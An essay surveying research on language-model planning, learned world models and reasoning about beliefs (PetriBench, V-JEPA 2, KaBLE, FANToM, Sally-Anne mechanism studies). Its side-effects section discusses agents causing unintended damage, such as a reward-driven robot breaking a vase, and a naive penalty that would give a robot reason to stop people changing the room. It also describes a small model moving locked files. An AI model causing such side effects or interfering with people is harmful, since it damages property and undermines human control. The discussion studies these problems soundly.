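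The random names show how much the models depend on what words like "truck" and "drive" suggest. With random names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle despite the names, in four of the eight kinds of puzzle. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

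McCarthy complained that the block-planning programs of 1985 did not use the fact, obvious to any child, that there is no point in putting block A on block B until the tower from B down is finished. The written reasoning also contained a strategy that follows this rule. Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the towers from scratch, which is wasteful but can be done without first simulating all the alternatives.

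*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared models that write a complete plan with agents that act one step at a time and can inspect the state at any time. One impossible action ended the attempt. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan but at most 40% by acting.

Acting should in principle be no harder, because an agent could read the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But the agents changed the state far more often than they looked at it, and most failures came from attempting impossible actions. The study used only 50 tasks and four models, at least one of them old and small (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so the best current agents may well do better. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the agents noticed this in fewer than 10% of attempts.

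### All flights at once

To know that a task is hopeless, one has to know something about every possible plan, and trying out plans one by one may never settle it. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested this kind of reasoning with Petri nets, a standard way to describe systems in which several things happen at once. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and add them to others. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, a transition t changes it to:

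```
M′(p)  =  M(p) − (tokens t takes from p) + (tokens t adds to p)
```

Places that the transition doesn't touch keep their tokens, as in STRIPS. Suppose a taxi company has three free taxis. One transition moves a token from "free" to "busy", and another moves it back. By stepping through the net, we can find that it takes two steps until two taxis are busy. But we can't rule out four busy taxis this way, because however many steps we try, there might be a longer sequence that we haven't tried. We can rule it out because both transitions leave the total at three.

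Half of PetriBench's questions concern a limited number of steps, and the other half concern everything that could ever happen. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% on the easy level, 90.9% on the medium level and 77.8% on the hard level, where guessing would get about 25%. At medium effort, its score on the hard level fell to 31.3%. Claude Opus 5 scored 71.7% on the hard level.

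These totals mix the two halves, but they set a minimum for each. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol got every limited question right at the medium level, it must have scored at least this on the rest:

```
2 × 90.9% − 100%  =  81.8%
```

Those are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. At least one current model can therefore do a good deal of the general reasoning McCarthy had in mind, though in an artificial setting. On the hard level, the same calculation gives only 55.6%, so it is unclear whether the model did much better than guessing.

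Smaller models show a clearer split. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to models with downloadable weights, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They then looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would explain who got what right. They found two. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it immediately changes. The other is judging which states are reachable at all and which facts every successful plan must bring about along the way. Their formula multiplies the two:

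```
p(right answer)  =  σ(local ability − local difficulty)
                    × σ(reachability ability − reachability difficulty)
```

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the local part gives 0.95 and the reachability part 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 0.19, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the local ability but barely affected judgments of reachability. The best results on PetriBench suggest that this limit is not the same for much larger models.

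Results on physical questions are similarly uneven. *MechReasoner* (2026) tests reasoning about physical mechanisms without exact numbers, roughly the kind of knowledge Hayes wanted to write down. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 79.7% of the questions about the consistency of states but only 23.1% of those about necessity. An answer counts only if every part is correct, and 65.6% of the individual parts of its answers about necessity were right.

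### Learned world models

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines the prediction task in two steps. Here s is the present state, a is the action, and the symbol ~ means "drawn from the probabilities given by":

```
s′ ~ T(s, a)      the action produces a new state
o′ ~ Ω(s′)        the agent observes something of that state
```

A world model estimates what an agent would observe if it took an action, without taking it. A language model can serve as one by describing the outcome in words. For example, before choosing where to click on a web page, WebDreamer describes what each possible click would do. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it did substantially better than agents that simply react.

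But better results don't prove that the predictions are good. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which agents trained on mismatched or meaningless predictions still showed much of the improvement. It also cites evidence that language models choose far better when they know the true outcome of each option, but that agents given an accurate simulator rarely use it well.

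Other world models learn from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues presented in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), is a well-documented example. It works like this:

1. A network called the encoder learns from more than a million hours of video. The training program hides parts of each clip, and the network has to predict a numerical summary of what is missing. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.
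2. The researchers then stop changing the encoder and train a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor receives the summary of the current camera image, the position of the arm and a movement, and predicts the summary of the next image. Training reduces the difference between that prediction and the summary of the image that really came next. The predictor also practices on its own output, so that small errors don't grow too quickly.
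3. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner proposes many movements, has the predictor work out where each would lead, and makes new proposals close to the best ones.
4. The arm carries out the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again.

The planner's choice comes down to one line:

```
choose the action a that minimizes
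    | predictor( encoder(image now), a ) − encoder(goal picture) |
```

The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms always reached the position in the picture. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. When intermediate pictures split the job into stages, they picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and the box in 65%. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds. The results also depended on where the camera was placed.

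V-JEPA 2 learned from video that a table stays where it is when a cup moves. This avoids the work of writing frame axioms, but no rule guarantees that the table will stay put in the system's predictions. The system is also a simulator of the kind McCarthy described. It can estimate what one movement will do, but it cannot express that a certain box is too wide for the gripper whatever the arm does.

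A simulator may also learn how things usually look without learning why. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training video generators on simulated shapes that obey simple laws of motion. The generators were almost perfect on new cases similar to the training videos but failed on cases outside that range. A generator trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator could turn a blue ball into a blue square. The generators seemed to imitate the closest training example and to treat color as more important than shape.

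This shows that a network can make nearly perfect predictions in familiar conditions without having learned the law behind them. It doesn't show that every video model works that way, since these generators learned from a narrow set of simple simulations and, unlike V-JEPA 2, produced complete images.

### Unfamiliar rules

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small artificial worlds whose rules an agent has to discover. The agent explores a world and then has to fill in missing parts of a recording, reach a goal, or notice that a rule has changed. People averaged 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9%, and the previous best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 27.5%.

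Claude scored 56% on reaching goals, 44% on missing parts and 20% on changed rules. These differences would make sense if it had learned only some of the rules. An agent can often reach a goal by knowing just the few rules that matter along the way, but any of the world's rules could be the one that changes. In 12 of the worlds, every model scored zero on all three tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses a similar idea. An agent plays short games on a colored grid, without instructions, and has to find out what its moves do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. At launch, people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. That result predates the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models, so it is a poor guide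 to what systems can do in December.

*MindTopo* (2026) tests topology, or how things connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models, completed 81.9% of the easy planning tasks, compared with 99.9% for people, but only 17.7% of the hard ones. As with the blocks problems, good performance on small problems still does not guarantee good performance on larger ones.

Robots are a more practical test, and two results from November 2026 show considerable progress. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported that, in a trial, a humanoid running its robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines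 with 96% success.

The two figures aren't comparable. Packing parts is one repeated job, and DeepMind's models are made for robots, while the language models had to manage ten different tasks. Neither figure measures prediction by itself, since a robot can succeed after a poor prediction by checking what happened and correcting its mistakes, or drop things despite predicting well.

### Side effects

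A robot can also predict perfectly how its actions will affect its task and still do damage that nobody told it to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made this a standard topic of AI safety research. In one example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the walls, the electrical sockets or anything else in the room.

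"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" remarks in a footnote that avoiding unwanted side effects seems related to the frame problem. The list of things a robot *should* leave unchanged is as endless as the list of things an action does leave unchanged. But solutions to the frame problem don't solve the problem of side effects. A complete list of what breaks vases would let a program predict whether a particular vase will break, but wouldn't give a robot any reason to avoid breaking it.

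An obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. That would give it a reason to stop other people from changing the room too. A better comparison is with what would have happened without the robot:

```
penalty  =  difference( the state now,
                        the state if the robot had done nothing )
```

This requires another prediction, about events that never happen. It also leaves open which differences matter, since moving some dust and breaking a vase both change the room. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 to penalize the robot for making states unreachable. Breaking the vase would then incur a penalty that moving dust would not, because only the dust can be put back as it was. The proposal makes good sense, but it relies on judgments of reachability, which barely improved with scale in Huang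 and colleagues' study.

An agent with a correct list of things to leave alone can still fail if it loses track of the list. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on files that can be locked or unlocked. The sessions were paired so that, after an announced change, the same file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. When the model acted without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in only four, which suggests that it was relying on the old status. When it reasoned first, it moved the locked file in four pairs and the unlocked file in 37.

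The researchers then gave the model a locked file along with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. It moved the file in 39 pairs. So the model's mistake was in working out the file's current state, and its action followed from that. Larger models would probably handle a single lock change, since they follow plain reassignments well, but a long session with many interacting changes is closer to the problems they still fail on.

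## Do language models reason correctly about what people believe?

A colleague who doesn't know that a file is locked will try to move it. To predict that, a program has to track what the colleague believes as well as the actual state of the file. It also has to track the descriptions under which people know things, as with Pat and the telephone numbers. Language models learn from text full of people who misunderstand one another, so they might have learned both skills. Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, argues that they can't have learned to track descriptions.

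### Are neural networks purely extensional?

*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, 2024) calls neural networks "purely extensional", meaning that they deal with what expressions refer to and not with the concepts behind them. Saba gives the reasoning behind this in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023), which argues that language models will always get intensional cases wrong, however large they become, because networks can process only numbers, while much human reasoning takes place at the level of concepts.

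Saba supported this with short prompts to a language model. One contained the fact that √256 = 16 and a sentence in which Mary is teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. Saba asked whether √256 could replace 16 in the sentence, and the model's answer was yes. But the boy may never have heard of square roots, so Mary wasn't teaching him that 7 + 9 = √256. Another prompt contained the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain and the sentence "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". The model's answer was again yes, and it produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid."

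The answer about John is plainly wrong, but some of Saba's other examples are less clear. In 2024 a model concluded that Mary had told her friends something about the capital of Spain, because she had told them something about Madrid. Saba counts this as a mistake because Mary might not know that Madrid is the capital. That is correct on the *de dicto* reading, which depends on how Mary would describe the city. On the *de re* reading, it only matters which city she talked about, so "the capital of Spain" can replace "Madrid". *Puzzles of Existential Generalisation from Type-theoretic Perspective* (2022) explains why such replacements are legitimate on the *de re* reading of belief sentences in general.

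The argument about numbers would also apply to a computer running McCarthy's theory of concepts, which processes only numbers and still keeps "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" apart. The distinction depends on what the numbers stand for. A language model receives "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" as different strings of words and turns them into different lists of numbers, but it has no contact with the city itself. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that these lists resemble Frege's senses more than his references. For example, two expressions for the same thing can have different lists, and an expression can have a list even if it refers to nothing. On this view, a model trained only on text has descriptions but no direct link to the things described, which is nearly the opposite of Saba's diagnosis. However, a model that represents two descriptions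 differently may still substitute one for the other where it shouldn't.

A few failed prompts show only how particular models handled particular wordings. If the architecture made such failures unavoidable, they would persist in later models, but nobody appears to have published a repetition of Saba's prompts on the models of 2025 or 2026. A new test would also need cases where the swap is correct. The right answer in all of Saba's examples of intension is supposed to be no, so a model that rejected every swap would get a perfect score. McCarthy's telephone puzzle is a better design because it includes dialing, for which the swap is correct.

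### Writing the description or finding the person

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, measured the two sides of the distinction separately. They gave models a list of the friends, enemies, parents and children among six people, and then a phrase to interpret in one of two ways:

```
phrase:               Amber's parent's friend
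intensional answer:   friend(parent(amber))
extensional answer:   Felicia
```

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 95.0% on the intensional task and 79.8% on the extensional one. The 32 people in the study did better on the extensional task, scoring 82.8% compared with 71.1% on the intensional one. The models did worst, at 66.1%, when they had to find the person in problems that used arbitrary letters in place of names and relations.

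A purely extensional system should not be better at writing out descriptions than at finding what they refer to. The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because few people write formulas in daily life and a model can produce many of these formulas just by rearranging the words. Evelo and colleagues' study included one of its five models because it was closely related to another but had extra training in reasoning. The weakness with extensions was much smaller in that model, so it may be temporary.

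This task shows that models can represent a description, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. It therefore doesn't test whether models recognize that replacing one description of a thing with another after "John thinks that" can make a true sentence false.

### KaBLE

The best-known test of how models handle belief is KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation", which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built from true and false statements in ten subjects. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The main types look like this:

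| What it tests | Example | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is it true that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis? | no, or undeterminable |
| Knowledge implies truth | I know that Venus is a planet. Is it true that Venus is a planet? | yes |
| The speaker's belief | I believe that cracking my knuckles gives me arthritis. Do I believe that? | yes |
| Another person's belief | James believes that cracking his knuckles gives him arthritis. Does James believe that? | yes |
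| Knowledge about knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that Venus is a planet. Does Mary know that? | yes |

The questions about belief are very easy, because the sentence before each one contains the answer. The answer is yes whether or not the belief is true.

The test results for 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. GPT-4o confirmed the speaker's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better with other people's false beliefs. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the speaker said "I believe", but lost only 1.6% in accuracy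 when the speaker said "Mary believes". For older models, the figures were 38.6% and 15.5%.

KaBLE's evidence on whether models understand that knowledge implies truth is weaker. A model that has already learned that Venus is a planet can answer yes without inferring anything from "I know". If the statement is false, the speaker can't know it, and the scoring doesn't treat any answer as definitely right. Models verified facts more accurately when the prompt included "I know" (92.1%, compared with 85.7% without such a phrase), but they may have taken the phrase merely as a hint that the answer was yes.

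### Correcting the speaker instead of answering

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When a model is asked what fraction the user *believes* people use, it replies that the figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to.

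A model that couldn't represent false beliefs should fail with Mary's too, so the figures for her suggest another explanation. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, describes the problem as a premature fact check. Developers want chatbots to correct users' mistakes, including false beliefs. On this reading, the model judges whether the belief is true instead of answering the user's question.

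Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation on ten models with downloadable weights. They first had another model classify the reasoning in 9,000 answers. In about 43% of them, the tested model had checked the fact. When the belief was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

They then added one sentence to the prompt. For "believe" and three similar expressions, it changed the average score on false beliefs as follows:

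| Added instruction | Right on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| none | 48.3% |
| Check the facts first | 37.2% |
| You may or may not check the facts | 56.8% |
| Your job is not to check facts | 80.7% |

The same models can do much better after a one-sentence reminder, so most of the failure can't come from an inability to represent a false belief. But the right answer to every question was yes, so the reminder might also have made the models more likely to answer yes to any question. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for agreeing. A question such as "I believe that X. Do I not believe that X?" would help to distinguish better reasoning about beliefs from a tendency to agree, but they leave that test for later work.

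Another of their experiments does include such a check. They reduced a model's attention to the disputed claim while it was writing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked instead whether the false claim was *true*, where the right answer is no, its score fell only from 83% to 80%, so it hadn't simply become more likely to say yes to any question. In the other nine models, however, the change helped little or not at all.

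The scores for individual models show no steady improvement with time or size. These are for "I believe":

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

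Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 are older than the Qwen 3.5 models but did better. All of them are neural networks, so differences this large point to how their developers trained them rather than to a limit that all neural networks share. Nobody appears to have published KaBLE scores for the leading closed models of 2026, and the newest models on the study's leaderboard date from early 2025.

The gap between true and false beliefs also varied with the verb. It was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was reversed, with models 14 points better on false claims. This fits the idea that models are checking facts, because a doubt about a false claim needs no correction. But the largest gap is partly due to the meaning of "remember", which usually implies truth, as "know" does. One could reasonably deny that a person vaguely remembers something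 that never happened.

Whether a fact check is welcome depends on the purpose. Most people who mention a medical myth would be glad to be corrected. But to predict a pupil's next mistake, a tutoring program has to record that the pupil believes 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, and it can't do that if it keeps replacing the belief with the right answer.

### Sally and Anne

Psychologists have a more demanding test, which they developed for children in the 1980s. They tell the child a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. They then ask where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" is reporting where the marble is. The correct answer is "in the basket", and to give it the child has to work out what Sally believes from what she saw, since the story doesn't state it.

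In the early 2020s, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models passed tests of this kind, but Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories made them fail. In one altered story, an object is in a transparent container, so the character can see what it is whatever the label says. A model that gets this wrong may lack an everyday fact about transparent containers rather than the idea of belief. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues developed a technique for testing such explanations by altering the stories a little at a time. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) summarizes the rest of this history. When researchers searched for stories that are hard for models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%, but adults sometimes fail altered stories too.

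Later models are better at a harder version called FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation and the model has to work out who heard what. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4 did so in 12.3% of scenarios in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun on a fifth of the test, in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original study.

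With 174 scenarios, chance could account for about seven points either way in GPT-5.5's score, much less than the 20-point gap. But some of the questions are faulty. In one scenario, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, says she is *back*, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina hasn't heard about the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she has, which is a sensible inference if he has mistaken her for Elena. Other errors were real. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answered as if Nathaniel had heard a story told before he joined the conversation.

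The models were better at choosing between two accounts of what one person believes than at listing everyone who knew something. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people out of such lists unless it was explicit in the conversation that they knew. A program that cooperates with several people needs these lists, for example to decide whom to tell about a change of plan.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how far such abilities could come from language alone by giving false-belief stories to 41 models with downloadable weights. Larger models were more sensitive to what the character knew, but people were more sensitive still. Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John if the text said "John thinks" than if it described where he looks. This bias was about as strong in people as in the models, so people could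 have learned it from how others use the word "thinks". But language statistics do not seem to fully explain people's sensitivity to what others know, since it was greater than the models'.

### How a model finds the answer

Correct answers don't show whether a model has worked out what Sally believes or has learned how this well-known kind of story ends. Sahin and colleagues looked inside two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, to find out. They used three kinds of problem with the same structure. In one, Alice either watches an object move or looks away. In another, a photograph either is or isn't out of date after something moves. The third is a few lines of the programming language Python:

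```
b = a.copy()     b keeps the old contents when a changes
b = a            b is another name for a, so it changes too
```

A copied list is like Alice when she looks away, because both preserve an earlier state of things.

The researchers studied the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a problem, transferred the output of a single head from one run to the other, and measured how much the answer shifted. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads, and two groups stood out. Heads in the middle-to-late layers detect whether the belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the present state of the world. Heads in later layers then retrieve either the old location or the new one.

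Much the same heads did the first job in all three kinds of problem. The researchers measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model was reading about Alice. This shifted the model's answers about her beliefs slightly more than adding the difference measured on belief stories did. The difference measured on Python code had about three quarters of that effect. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker, with only 36% of the effect of differences measured on code itself.

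This is good evidence that the model does more than remember how stories about Sally end, because the code contains no characters and no story. It also counts against a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds, though Sahin and colleagues don't rule out some belief-specific processing as well. In people, one region of the brain responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Both models are small and fairly old, so larger models may work differently, and the stories came from only three templates.

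### Two descriptions of one thing

A mechanism that detects outdated records suits Sally, whose belief was true until Anne moved the marble, but not Pat. Nothing has changed since he learned Mike's number, and he may have no false beliefs. He just doesn't know that Mary has the same number. If a program represented his knowledge as a copy of the world, however recent, the copy would include Mary's number too, and the program would wrongly conclude that he knows it. In the Python problem, the line `b = a` also gives one thing two names, but there one name can always replace the other, while after "Pat knows" that replacement can turn a true sentence into a false one.

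The popular tests cover false beliefs well. They also give some evidence about whether models track who has heard what and, less reliably, whether they recognize that knowledge implies truth. They hardly test the problem that gave intension its name, which is deciding whether two descriptions are interchangeable. KaBLE repeats the same statement in the question, so it never tests this. The few direct tests are older. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) examined whether the models of the time represented opaque contexts. *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (Kamath and Bradford, 2023) examined sentences like "Lilo believes an alien is on the loose", which may or may not mean that Lilo knows it is an alien.

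Familiar examples would no longer make a good test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that he is her coworker Clark Kent. So many texts discuss this example that a model could answer correctly from memory. One of Saba's lesser-known examples may be a better test. John knows the rules about interns, and Mary is an intern, but the example doesn't state that John knows she is one. The model answered that he would apply the rules to her. This mistake leads to a wrong prediction about what John will do, and it doesn't depend on a fine point about *de re* readings. Adding a second version, in which somebody tells John that Mary is an intern, would also detect a model that always answers no.
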